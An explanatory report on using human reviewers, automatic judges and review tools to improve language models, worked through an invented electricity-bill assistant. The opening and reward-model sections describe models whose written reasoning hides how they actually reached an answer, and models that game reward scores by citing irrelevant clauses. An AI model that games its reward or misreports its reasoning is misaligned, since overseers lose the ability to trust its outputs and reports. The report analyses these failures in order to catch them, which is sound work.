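# Human feedback for improving the reasoning of language models: review tools, automatic judges and the limits of loops without people

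## The feedback loop and where people enter it

Human feedback is any judgement of a language model's output that a person makes and developers then use to improve the model. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text and writes new text in reply to a question or instruction. Current models work through problems in many steps and make errors in the steps as well as the answers, so developers rarely get a good system at the first attempt. They run a *feedback loop*, in which they collect outputs, judge them, change something and judge again.

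People are slower and more expensive than the models they judge, so over about ten years researchers have handed parts of the judging to programs and other models. The results have been very good in mathematics and programming and less certain elsewhere.

### One turn of the loop

An invented assistant checks household electricity bills. A customer uploads a bill, and the assistant looks up the supplier's tariff, recalculates what the household owes and explains any difference. It gives 10,000 answers a month, and 20% of them are wrong. A reviewer who knows tariffs needs 6 minutes per answer and costs $60 an hour, so each review costs $6. Reviewing every answer would take 1,000 hours and cost $60,000 a month.

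A turn of the loop begins with recording a *trace*, the complete record of one run: the input, the steps the assistant wrote, its tool calls (here, queries to a tariff database and their results) and the final output. Vendors of logging software define a trace differently, so two teams' trace counts may not match.

A model's *written reasoning*, which researchers also call its chain of thought, is the steps it writes before its answer. These steps may not match how the model reached the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several experiments in which models followed a hint that researchers had planted in the question but never mentioned it in their reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on two large models. On easy recall questions, the probes could identify the final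 answer long before the written steps revealed it. On hard science questions, the written steps looked more like real reasoning. The bill assistant could likewise copy the total printed on the bill and then write out a tidy recalculation. A reviewer who read only those steps would pass it, so the tool calls are better evidence.

The next step is judging. A *reviewer* is a person who reads outputs and records a verdict, called a *label*. A label may cover the whole answer ("wrong") or one step ("used the day rate for night-time units").

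Some of the assistant's tasks are *verifiable tasks*, meaning a fixed program can mark the answers. For example, if a household used 310 units at 28 cents each and pays a standing charge of $12, a few lines of code can confirm that it owes $98.80. Such a program is called a *code check*. Similar programs include unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one, and proof checkers, which verify every line of a formal mathematical proof.

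The rest of the work is an *open-ended task*. Suppose the tariff has a night rate of 22 cents, and the household used 100 of its 310 units at night. The household then owes $92.80. The code check still passes $98.80 because the multiplication is correct, and only someone or something that reads the tariff can catch the $6 error. Code is even less able to check whether the explanation would make sense to the customer. For such tasks, developers often use a *judge*, a language model that scores outputs in place of a reviewer. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves the word "verifier" for checks with a guarantee of soundness, which judges lack.

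Then the developers choose a change. Say a reviewer reads 100 traces drawn at random, which takes 10 hours and costs $600. About 20 of the answers will be wrong. If eight of those have the night-rate mistake, there may be about 800 such answers a month, though the sample is small, so the true figure could be half that or nearly twice that. The obvious remedy is to add a line to the assistant's standing instructions telling it to look up the time bands before it multiplies.

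The developers apply the change and test again. The new version will almost certainly do better on the same 100 bills, since they wrote the instruction to fix mistakes in those bills. To find out whether the gain is real, they need a *held-out set* of examples that they never use for tuning. It should include bills that the old version got right, because an assistant with a new instruction about night rates may start finding night rates in tariffs that have none. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Q: How many examples do I need for an eval?*, teach engineers much the same order: read traces, build code checks or judges for the failures they find, and keep a set of examples to rerun after every change.

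### Four places for a person

A person can stand at four places in this cycle: setting the criteria, labelling outputs, checking the judge and approving the change.

*Setting the criteria* means deciding what counts as a wrong answer. For example, someone has to decide whether an answer is wrong if it gives the correct total but doesn't tell the customer that the refund deadline is next week. Such decisions are hard to make in advance. In *AI Evals*, a longer guide, Husain and Shankar warn of "criteria drift", in which people's idea of a good answer shifts as they read more answers. If they are right, the person who sets the criteria has to read at least some outputs, and the team cannot treat its first rules as final.

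*Labelling outputs* is the stage where cost grows with volume. At $6 an answer, the bill company can afford hundreds of labels a month but probably not 10,000.

*Checking the judge* takes far fewer labels. The team has reviewers and the judge mark the same outputs, called a *calibration set*, and counts the judge's errors of each kind. *Sensitivity* is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Suppose the set holds 160 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and the judge passes 144 of the right ones and fails 28 of the wrong ones. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 70%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rates in its illustration. Over a month's 10,000 answers, 80% of them right, this judge would fail 800 right answers and pass 600 wrong ones. Its pass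 rate would be 78%, which is close to the true 80% only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel.

The 200 reviews cost $1,200 and are worth that only if the reviewers are right. Lee and colleagues assume that reviewers agree or have a rule for settling disputes. The terminology can also be confusing, because *AI Evals* uses "positive" to mean an error. Its "true positive rate" is therefore the share of failures caught, which this report calls specificity.

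*Approving the change* means looking at the test results and deciding whether the new version goes to customers. In their survey, Chen and colleagues sort self-improving systems by who does this. In some, a person reviews each change. In others, an automatic signal does the scoring while people audit the results and decide on release. Nearly all the papers in the survey study this second kind. A few systems generate, validate and apply their own changes with no human review. Chen and colleagues point out that their scheme takes the objective as given, so it records who checks a change against the current criterion but not whether that criterion is still the right one. A careful approver may therefore go on approving changes that serve an outdated idea of a good answer.

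A *closed loop* is a feedback loop in which no person sees the outputs or the scores between one change and the next, though people may have written the criteria before it started. Some engineers use the phrase differently. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) calls a loop "open" when a team computes a score but does not act on it, and closing the loop means using the scores to change the system. In that sense, the bill assistant's loop is closed even with a reviewer at every step.

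### Changing a product and training a model

Developers run the loop in two settings, and people fit into them differently.

In a product, the team changes the model's instructions (the *prompt*), its tools and the documents it can look up, but not the model itself. The new line about night rates is one such change. A person can read it in ten seconds and object to it, and *AI Evals* advises teams to have a person review such edits when a model proposes them. A review cycle typically lasts two to four weeks, which leaves time for a person to take part at all four places.

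Training changes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. In reinforcement learning, the usual method here, the model produces many outputs, each output gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run of 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 outputs per question, or 5.3 million outputs in total. At the bill reviewer's pace and pay, labelling them all would take about 530,000 hours and cost $32 million. An approver can't read the change to the model either, because it is spread over 671 billion weights, so they can judge the new model only by its behaviour.

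So training needs a *proxy score*, an automatic score that stands in for what people want from the system. A code check can supply it where the task is verifiable. For open-ended tasks developers often build a *reward model*: they train one model to give scores, then train another to raise them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, fitted theirs to comparisons, because people often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on either. If the reward model gives output A the score a and output B the score b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

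P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

If two explanations of the same bill score 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a reviewer prefers the higher-scoring one is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the comparisons people made. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, to allow for mistakes.

A proxy score is useful only to the extent that it matches what people want, and training can weaken that match. Suppose the bill company's reward model has learned that reviewers like explanations that cite the tariff. The assistant cites more clauses, the score goes up, and at first customers get better explanations. Later the assistant cites clauses that have nothing to do with the bill, and the score keeps rising. *Over-optimisation* is the point past which raising the proxy score lowers true quality. Ye and Benton (2026), in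 *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, reached it within a few hundred training steps when a weak model did the scoring.

### From preferences to verifiable rewards

Christiano and colleagues (2017), at OpenAI and DeepMind, used human feedback to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of it was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement for which nobody knew how to write a scoring rule. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to language at OpenAI. A team of 40 contractors wrote model answers and ranked the system's outputs. The researchers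 fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained the language model against it. The contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. In December 2022, *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that an assistant could be made less harmful without human labels for harmfulness. People wrote about ten principles. A model used them to criticise and rewrite its own replies, then to choose the better of two replies, and its choices trained the reward model. Crowdworkers rated the result at least as harmless as a model trained on human labels. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, and the crowdworkers' ratings were also human feedback, collected at the end of the process.

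DeepSeek then dropped reward models for reasoning tasks in its 2025 run, because it had found that models learn to exploit them in large-scale training. For a first model, R1-Zero, it used code to check whether the final answer matched the known one, whether a program passed its test cases and whether the output was in the right format. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without anyone labelling its reasoning. People had still set the criteria by choosing questions with known answers, and the method could not be used on questions without them. To teach the finished model, R1, to write and to answer general questions, DeepSeek returned to reward models, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. It used human annotation where it had no reliable signal.

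Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's engineers set goals and left much of the method to the model. In one safety experiment it describes, agents ran the work from start to finish, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic describes a fully closed loop, in which models build and train their successors, as a future development.

The bill company faces the same decision on a small scale. It can check the arithmetic with code today. For the tariff rules and the explanations, it could pay $60,000 a month for a label on every answer, pay $1,200 for a calibration set and then rely on an automatic judge, or involve no people once the criteria are written. It has to work out which of the four places still need a person and what it costs to keep one there.

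## Reading outputs and sorting the failures

With a pass rate of 80%, the bill company knows that one answer in five is wrong, but not what is wrong with those answers. Someone has to find that out before the team can write criteria or choose a fix. In *error analysis*, engineers read a sample of traces, note what went wrong in each and sort the notes into categories. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, call it the most important activity in evaluation. In *AI Evals*, they estimate that error analysis and evaluation took 60% to 80% of development time across the projects they worked on.

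### The procedure

The method comes from qualitative research in the social sciences, and its main rule is to read before naming any categories. The team gathers traces that cover different kinds of user and task. A reviewer reads each one and writes a free-form note on the first thing that went wrong. For the bill assistant, the notes might read "charged all 310 units at the day rate", "used last year's price list" or "total is right, but the refund deadline is next week and the answer leaves it out". Researchers call this stage *open coding*. In the next stage, *axial coding*, the reviewer groups similar notes into failure categories, labels every trace with them and counts how often each occurs. A model can draft the groups. The reviewer then improves the names and splits any group that mixes two causes, as described in *Error analysis*, a guide from the logging software company Langfuse.

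The reviewer notes only the first failure because early mistakes cause later ones. If the assistant looks up the wrong supplier, it will get the unit price, the standing charge and the explanation wrong, and correcting the supplier fixes all three. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a similar case in which one planning error causes four visible defects.

The rule works less well when an agent recovers. Suppose the assistant misspells a supplier's name, gets an error from the database, corrects the spelling and then applies the wrong rate. The first failure is the misspelling, which did no harm. *AgentRx* (2026), a study of how agents fail, marked every failure in a trace, including those the agent recovered from, and then picked out the earliest one from which it did not recover. This takes more time per trace and is probably worthwhile only for long runs with many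 tool calls.

Husain and Shankar also tell reviewers to record problems the model didn't cause, and to look for causes only after the team has decided what to fix. If the tariff database lacks a small supplier, for example, that supplier's customers get a useless answer whatever the model does, and the reviewer should still record it.

Suppose the reviewer sorts the 20 wrong answers from the earlier sample of 100 bills as follows.

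| Failure category | Traces out of 100 | Answers a month | Average loss to the customer | Total loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges night units at the day rate | 8 | 800 | $6 | $4,800 |
| Uses an out-of-date tariff | 5 | 500 | $4 | $2,000 |
| Leaves out a refund deadline | 4 | 400 | $9 | $3,600 |
| Adds the standing charge twice | 2 | 200 | $12 | $2,400 |
| Cites a tariff clause that does not exist | 1 | 100 | $0 | $0 |

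The night rate comes first because it is the most common failure, it costs customers the most, and the team can try to fix it with one line in the instructions. After that, the order depends on whether the company ranks failures by frequency or by money. The out-of-date tariffs are the next most common, while the refund deadlines are the next most expensive. The double standing charge ranks low on both lists, but a code check will catch it with little work, so it makes sense to deal with it the same day.

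The small counts are unreliable. Another 100 traces could easily reverse a difference of five to four, and a failure that appears once in 100 traces could affect anywhere from about three answers a month to more than 500.

It also helps to know which inputs the failures come from. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures for this:

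coverage = wrong answers in the group / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

If 25 of the 100 bills have a night rate and the assistant gets 8 of those wrong, the group has a coverage of 8/20, or 40%, and an error ratio of 8/17, or 0.47. Stringham and colleagues considered a group worth warning users about if its ratio was 0.5 or more. A developer can use the same numbers to decide where to look for more traces.

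### How many traces to read

In September 2026 Husain and Shankar advised engineers to read at least 30 traces by hand before a model suggests any failures, and at least 100 in all. A model's early guesses can bias the reader, who may then miss failures that only someone who knows the product would notice. After the first 30, a coding agent can search the remaining traces for similar cases, and the reviewer accepts or rejects each one. The reviewer continues past 100 until new traces stop revealing new categories or changing old ones, a point qualitative researchers call *theoretical saturation*. *AI Evals*, however, treats the 100 as a pool from which the agent picks the most informative traces, so the reviewer need not read them all.

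For the bill company, 30 traces take three hours and cost $180. Jarmak points out that no controlled experiment supports the figure of 100, but still recommends the procedure because other people can audit it. Some research suggests that categories do settle at about this scale. For *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), four people sorted the failures of programs that repair reported software bugs. They drafted categories from 50 random traces of one agent, refined them and needed no new ones after working through 150 cases.

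That is encouraging for common failures in a narrow task. Rare failures are a matter of arithmetic. If a failure occurs in a share p of answers, the chance that n random traces contain no example of it is

P(miss) = (1 − p)^n.

If a failure occurs in 1% of answers, a sample of 100 traces has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no examples of it. Reducing that chance to 5% requires at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) traces, which rounds up to 299. The other rows use the same formula.

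| Share of answers with the failure | Chance that 30 traces miss it | Chance that 100 traces miss it | Traces for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | under 0.1% | 29 |
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 2% | 55% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 2,995 |

At the bill company, a failure that occurs 1% of the time reaches 100 customers a month, and 299 reviews cost $1,794. A reviewer who sees the failure only once may put it down to chance, and would need to read 473 traces for a 95% probability of seeing it at least twice.

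The same arithmetic applies to the stopping rule. If 30 more random traces add no categories to the reviewer's list, the failures still missing from it could together affect nearly 10% of answers, or close to 1,000 a month. After 100 traces with nothing new, they could affect about 3%.

Sampling by group solves part of this problem. Suppose 5% of bills come from households that sell solar power back to the grid, and the assistant gets one in five of those wrong. These errors affect only 1% of all bills, but a reviewer who reads 14 solar bills has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The reviewer must then multiply the 20% error rate by the 5% share of bills before entering the result in the table, or solar bills will look like the company's biggest problem. Someone also has to suspect beforehand that solar bills are different. Husain, on his site hamel.dev, therefore combines a random baseline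 with targeted review, and *AI Evals* suggests finding the targets by clustering the traces or sorting them by user complaints.

### One expert or several

Husain and Shankar want one person, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", to have the final word on what counts as a failure. *Should product managers and engineers collaborate on error analysis?* (hamel.dev, 2025) has the two groups start together. Engineers notice failed lookups and tool errors, while product managers notice confusing answers and missing features. Once they share an understanding of the product, a domain expert or a product manager who knows what users need takes over and judges by results. For a booking assistant, the expert checks whether the customer now has an appointment and leaves the tool calls to the engineers. A single reader is also cheaper. Three people reading the same 100 bills would cost $1,800 instead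 of $600, and they would need a way to settle disagreements.

How much reviewers disagree depends on what they have to decide. For *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025), Atla, which makes evaluation tools, had experts go step by step through about 50 failed traces from a test of customer-service agents. Atla measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The experts agreed on where the errors were (0.865) but hardly at all on the type of error when they had to choose from a fixed list (0.094). When Atla grouped their free-text comments by meaning, agreement rose to 0.759. The sample is small, but it supports writing notes before choosing categories. It also suggests that a single careful reader will find most of the errors a group would.

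But every trace in that part of the experiment was already a known failure. Disagreements over whether an answer is wrong at all are more awkward. In a study by Shankar and others of a task that involved tweets, one participant wanted the model to ignore any name written as a hashtag, and another wanted it to keep the name without the hash sign. Both were sensible readings of the same rule. With one expert in charge, such a disagreement never comes up, and that person's reading becomes the standard without anyone choosing it. An expert in tariffs may also stop noticing jargon that confuses customers. The bill company could limit these problems by having a second person from outside the team read 20 of the same traces, which costs $120.

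### Criteria that change with reading

The hashtag case comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the term *criteria drift*. The paper describes EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks. A model proposes criteria and writes several checks for each, some as code and some as instructions for a judge. Meanwhile the user marks outputs as good or bad, and for each criterion the tool keeps the check that best matches those marks.

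Nine practitioners who had built products on language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. For each of 100 tweets, the model had to extract up to three well-known names and write a sentence about each name. Six participants began by asking the tool to suggest criteria, one wrote a criterion and then asked for suggestions, and two graded outputs first.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output in which an extracted name was not a proper noun, but after more reading they wanted to pass outputs in which most of the names were. One participant admitted to failing outputs that seemed acceptable in order to stay consistent with earlier marks. Another, who had skipped the reading at the start, said the tool should make everyone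 look at 20 examples first. When asked whether the finished checks matched their marks, participants answered from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to mark outputs but have to mark outputs to find out what their criteria are. The study is weak evidence of how long people's criteria keep changing, because its nine participants spent less than an hour on someone else's task. Someone who has handled electricity bills for ten years would probably start with firmer views. But the researchers doubt that more time would stop the changes, because participants were adapting their criteria to this particular model's outputs, and a new model or prompt will produce different ones. They compare the process to teachers revising a marking scheme once they have seen the common mistakes.

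Early labels therefore go out of date. If the reviewer decides at the fortieth bill that leaving out a refund deadline is a failure, the first 39 labels still follow the old rule. The table's count of four cases is reliable only if the reviewer goes back over those 39 bills. *AI Evals* also advises against writing a detailed scoring guide before reading the outputs, since reviewers ticking off its items may overlook problems that are not on it.

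### Whether a model can do the reading

If a model could do error analysis, it could read all 10,000 of the bill company's answers every month, and rare failures would no longer be missed because the sample was small. The debate is mostly about whether a person should read answers first, since few people object to using models at all.

In September 2026, Husain tested the fully assisted version, Anthropic's add-on for its coding agent that builds evaluations and then improves an application against them (Husain, 2026, *Claude's new auto eval tool*). Husain and a colleague, Isaac Flath, ran it on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. Claude listed several possible failures and asked them to pick one to turn into a check, recommending the rules for transferring calls. They had not read any conversations yet, so they could not tell whether this failure was real or important. They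 accepted the recommendation, as they thought most users would. The resulting check combined four different faults into a single pass-or-fail result. Claude then asked whether they would have scored any case differently, without showing them enough of the conversations to answer.

Yet Husain also thought the add-on found more real issues, including problems with handing callers to staff, than any other one-shot tool they had tried. Husain advised holding off for now, and the add-on's developer promised changes. This was one demonstration on one dataset, and Husain and Shankar teach a course in the manual method and publish rival tools. The complaint about order still seems sound, because a person who hasn't read the conversations has no basis for accepting or rejecting the model's list.

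Their own alternative is a set of instruction files for coding agents (Husain and Shankar, 2026, *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*). One of these, *error-discovery* from ai-evals-course, has the agent study the data, build a page for reading it and cluster the traces to choose a varied sample. The person then writes the notes and decides what counts as a failure. As the notes come in, the agent updates the list of categories, checks earlier traces for each new pattern and picks the next trace based on the labels so far, a technique called active learning (Husain, 2026, *Automating Error Analysis*). Checking earlier traces helps with criteria drift, because the reviewer doesn't have to remember which of the first 39 bills had a refund deadline.

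IBM's free program *CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) automates more. A judge gives each output a score and a written critique. The program drops outputs with perfect scores. A model then shortens the remaining critiques, lists the recurring issues, merges duplicates and matches each critique to the issues on the list. The user gets a table of issues with percentages and can click through to examples. On a set of school mathematics problems, *CLEAR* found no issue in 78.4% of one model's answers and calculation errors in 13.2%.

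Users can let the judge find issues unaided or give it their own criteria. On questions about documents, the judge with supplied criteria flagged unsupported claims that the unaided judge missed, while the unaided judge flagged answers that broke off abruptly. Twelve practitioners who tried the program rated it higher for saving time (4.25) than for trustworthiness (3.83). Some found its categories vague or could not tell which errors were serious. The study collected their opinions but did not check whether the listed issues were correct.

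Several studies have compared the categories found by models and by people. Two of them used TRAIL, a set of 117 agent traces in which four software experts had marked the errors using a list of 20 types. In *Agentic CLEAR*, Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer (2026) ran an extended version of the program on these traces and matched its issues to the 12 types that concern reasoning and planning. With GPT-5 as judge, the issues covered all 12. Agreement on individual traces was much weaker, as measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a method misses true errors or reports false ones. Averaged over the types, the program scored 0.459, against 0.288 for random guesses. When every label counted equally, it scored 0.497, against 0.459 for a rule that always named the four most common types. With a smaller judge, the issues covered only 10 types, and the two judges gave noticeably different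 accounts of the same behaviour.

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaMAST, a system in which models draw up failure categories from an agent's own traces, with no human labels. A panel of four models labelled the TRAIL traces twice, once with the experts' list of categories and once with AdaMAST's. Agreement with the experts on broad areas of failure was 0.682 with AdaMAST's categories and 0.516 with the experts' own, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. AdaMAST's categories also differed greatly between applications, and across six domains, two lists shared on average only 14% of their combined entries.

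This supports half of Husain and Shankar's position. Categories drawn from the traces beat categories fixed in advance, but here no person read the traces. AdaMAST accepts a list of categories once several models apply it consistently, and Cemri and colleagues note that consistency does not make the categories correct. The experts' labels also came from a list of error types that people had already settled on. A test like this can't show whether a model would notice, before anyone had said so, that customers care about refund deadlines.

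Stringham and colleagues got mixed results from a more direct test. They found groups of questions that a model often got wrong, such as those testing a particular school mathematics skill, and checked whether four automatic methods would rediscover them. Giving a strong model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common came close to rediscovering the groups in some cases, but an earlier method based on clustering did not. Adding the failing model's written reasoning did not reliably help.

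Other researchers mix the two. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), people and several models built the categories together, because the researchers feared that their own intuition would be biased and leave things out. Husain and Shankar worry about bias from the model, and both concerns are reasonable. The EvalGen study found direct evidence of human inconsistency. It also compared EvalGen with SPADE, an automatic system that takes no human input on criteria. On product descriptions, EvalGen's checks, based on criteria the researchers had chosen, caught 73% of bad outputs and SPADE's caught 49%, with the same false alarm rate. On medical transcripts the two caught the same share, though SPADE used five checks and EvalGen used three. The researchers had written both the criteria and the correct labels, which probably favoured EvalGen.

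A model can also select the traces a person reads. The judge from the calibration example, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, would flag 2,200 of the month's 10,000 answers. If it catches a failure that occurs in 1% of answers as often as it catches other kinds, 70 of the 100 cases will be flagged. A reviewer who reads 100 random flagged traces then has a 4% chance of seeing no case of the failure, compared with 37% for 100 traces drawn at random from all the answers.

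Suppose the judge doesn't count leaving out a refund deadline as a failure. It will flag only about 10 of the 100 answers with that failure, by accident. The reviewer's chance of missing the failure rises to 63%, which is worse than if the reviewer read answers at random. So the bill company could sensibly spend most of its reading time on traces that a judge has flagged, but every month it should also read some drawn at random from all the answers.

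## Tools for reviewing a model's reasoning

A reviewer needs somewhere to read traces and record what is wrong with them. A spreadsheet is enough for the first 30 bills. After that, the team has to choose a tool. It should first decide what reviewers will record, because a tool that handles one kind of label well may handle another badly.

### What the reviewer records

The simplest label is a pass or a fail for the whole answer. The bill reviewer spends almost all of the 6 minutes finding the tariff and redoing the calculation, and adding the label takes almost no time. These labels give the team a failure rate. If a judge marks the same answers, the labels also form a calibration set. After a change, the team can rerun the failed bills to check whether they now pass. But a fail label alone doesn't show the team what to fix.

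A reviewer's written critiques supply the failure categories, and a developer can paste good ones into a judge's instructions as examples, but a team has to sort them before it can count them. Langfuse's *Error Analysis for LLM Applications* demonstrates the note-taking and sorting stages, called open and axial coding, on a chatbot that helps parents use their phones. Once the team has sorted the notes into eight categories, the reviewer goes through the conversations again and answers yes or no for each category. On 100 traces that makes 800 more judgements, though most should be quick for someone who has already read the trace.

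A preference is a choice between two answers to the same question. LangChain's *Pairwise annotation queues for comparing agent outputs* recommends preferences for qualities such as tone and usefulness, which are hard to score against a *rubric* (a written list of criteria). Developers can use preferences to train a reward model or to compare a new prompt with the old one. A preference only ranks the two answers, so the preferred one can still be wrong. Suppose two versions of the bill assistant both charge the night units at the day rate and report $98.80 instead of $92.80, but the new version explains its sum more clearly. The reviewer prefers the new version, even though its total is still $6 too high. A team that collects preferences on bills should therefore ask for a pass or fail as well.

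Labelling each step takes the most work. For *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), four people labelled 437 traces in which models had answered questions from supplied documents. Two people independently marked every step as supported by the documents or not, and chose an error category for each unsupported step. A fifth person settled disagreements. Although the traces averaged fewer than five steps, the task required more than 4,000 labels.

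Chance-corrected agreement among the labellers for *GRACE* was 0.82 on whether a step was supported and 0.75 on the error category, whereas Atla's experts reached only 0.094 on the type of error. The *GRACE* labellers had training and only four categories to choose from for each kind of task, which probably explains much of the difference.

Step labels show where a run first went wrong, and developers can use them to train a model that scores steps. Pham and colleagues report that adding a step-level score to training made models' answers more accurate and their reasoning more reliable.

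Suppose a typical bill trace has 12 steps, and labelling each step takes the reviewer an extra 30 seconds. A short critique adds a minute, and reading a second answer to the same bill adds two minutes.

| What the reviewer records | Minutes per bill | Cost of 100 bills |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 6 | $600 |
| Pass or fail with a short critique | 7 | $700 |
| Preference between two answers | 8 | $800 |
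| Pass or fail with a label on every step | 12 | $1,200 |

The team can cut the cost in the last row to $720 by labelling steps only in the 20 or so wrong answers, but it may then miss faults in runs that end well. Among the *GRACE* traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. That share may not hold for ordinary traffic, because Pham and colleagues chose traces on which three judges disagreed. Still, the bill assistant could easily reach a right answer through a faulty step. If it reads last year's price list for a supplier whose prices haven't changed, the total will be right this year and wrong as soon as the prices change. Labelling the steps of ten right answers as well costs another $60 and gives the team some chance of noticing such faults.

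### Platforms, annotation software and home-made pages

Most teams already use a platform that logs traces, and the main ones now include review queues. LangChain's *Use annotation queues* describes the queues in LangSmith. A team fills a queue by hand or with a rule that selects, for example, runs with errors or low user ratings. It writes instructions and a rubric and sets how many reviewers must finish each item. Reviewers can't see one another's scores, but everyone can see the comments, so a careless comment can sway the others. A second kind of queue lets reviewers compare two outputs side by side and choose the one they prefer. Reviewers can also correct an output and save it as a reference example. When the item is a whole conversation, they can score it against the rubric but can't attach notes, which is awkward for a team still doing open coding.

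Langfuse's *Annotation Queues* describes a similar system. Reviewers can score and comment on a whole trace, a single operation inside it or a session of several traces, and the platform measures how well their scores agree with a judge's. Langfuse's error analysis guide describes two practical problems. Users can't change a queue after creating it, so the second pass needs a new queue, though the old scores carry over. In some applications, the top level of a trace is also empty, so reviewers see nothing unless they open the model call inside it.

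Phoenix, a platform from Arize, accepts labels as categories, numbers or free text. It also records who or what produced each label, which matters when models label alongside people.

Logging platforms suit engineers, who want to see every call with its timing and raw data, while general annotation software better suits a tariff expert, who wants to see the bill. Label Studio, a program for labelling many kinds of data, now has a template for agent runs, described in HumanSignal's *Agent Evaluation*. The reviewer reads the steps in order and marks each one correct, partial or incorrect. The reviewer can also add an overall verdict, rubric scores from 1 to 5, failure tags and a critique. The program saves each part separately, so a team can leave some blank. The template comes with tags such as "stale data" and "wrong tool", which the bill company should replace with the categories from its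 own reading, or its reviewers will have to sort tariff mistakes into categories that weren't designed for them. The template works only in the Enterprise and Starter Cloud versions. A tutorial from HumanSignal suggests keeping traces in LangSmith for the engineers and sending them to Label Studio for the experts, which means running two systems.

Potato, another annotation program, converts 15 trace formats, including exports from LangSmith and Langfuse. It calculates agreement between reviewers, who can rate whole runs or single steps, mark a passage of text as unsupported, or compare two runs. A team can also give new reviewers a short training round with a pass mark and include traces with known answers to check their work. Potato runs from configuration files and typed commands, so someone technical has to set it up.

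The other choice is to build a page for one product, as hamel.dev's *What makes a good custom interface for reviewing LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends. Such a page shows each output as the user would see it, with emails laid out as emails, and collapses less important details. A progress counter and keyboard shortcuts help the reviewer keep a steady pace. The bill company's page could show the customer's bill next to the tariff rows that the assistant retrieved, so the reviewer wouldn't have to look them up.

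Suppose a custom review page cuts review time from 6 minutes to 4 and takes a developer two days to build, at a cost of $1,200. It pays for itself after 600 reviews, or two months at 300 a month. Coding agents have made such pages much cheaper to build, and a team can keep its labels in Langfuse and connect its own page through the API. Hamel.dev also advises teams to leave out features that aren't worth the upkeep and to show reviewers the traces that automatic checks have flagged. Showing reviewers flagged traces is sound only if the team also reads some traces at random.

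### Annotrace, a workbench for labelling steps

In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) complain that every study of why agents fail begins with hand labelling, for which the researchers build their own throwaway tool. They add that logging platforms offer no structured labelling and that annotation software does not represent individual steps. The documentation for LangSmith, Label Studio and Potato shows that this is no longer true of all such tools, but Annotrace combines several features that a team would otherwise have to assemble.

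The main example is a run on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. One model, the coordinator, passed smaller questions to two workers that could search. It first asked a worker for notable American character actors. The worker answered Charlie Chaplin after four cycles of searching and, when asked again, Marlon Brando after four more. Neither answer helped. The coordinator then asked who owned KWPW, and the other worker found the name Bill McCutcheon in two cycles. Last, the coordinator asked whether McCutcheon was an actor. The reply was yes, although the written reasoning behind it identified him as a software engineer. The final answer, Bill McCutcheon, was correct.

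This run counts as a success under a pass-or-fail label, but Huang and colleagues labelled nine of its steps and marked five as faults. The eight unnecessary cycles wasted money and time, and a developer could probably remove them by stopping the coordinator from repeating questions. The contradictory check is more worrying, because the same kind of error could get a wrong name approved in the next run.

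Annotrace reads six formats: OpenTelemetry (an open standard for logging), LangSmith, Langfuse, ordinary chat logs, and two formats from research on agents. It detects the format from the file's contents and converts the run into a list of steps, each with a kind, such as a tool call, and the name of the model or tool that acted. The list is nested for four of the formats, so the reviewer can see which worker's steps belong to which request. It is flat for chat logs and one of the research formats. When a worker's whole search is in one block of text, the program splits it into cycles of thinking, acting and reading the response. Reviewers are then not asked to label the whole block, so nobody labels the same work twice.

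The reviewer writes the questions. Each question has its own list of possible answers, can apply only to certain kinds of step, and can depend on an earlier answer. The bill company might ask "Is this the right tariff?" at every database query, and "What is wrong with it?" only if the answer is no.

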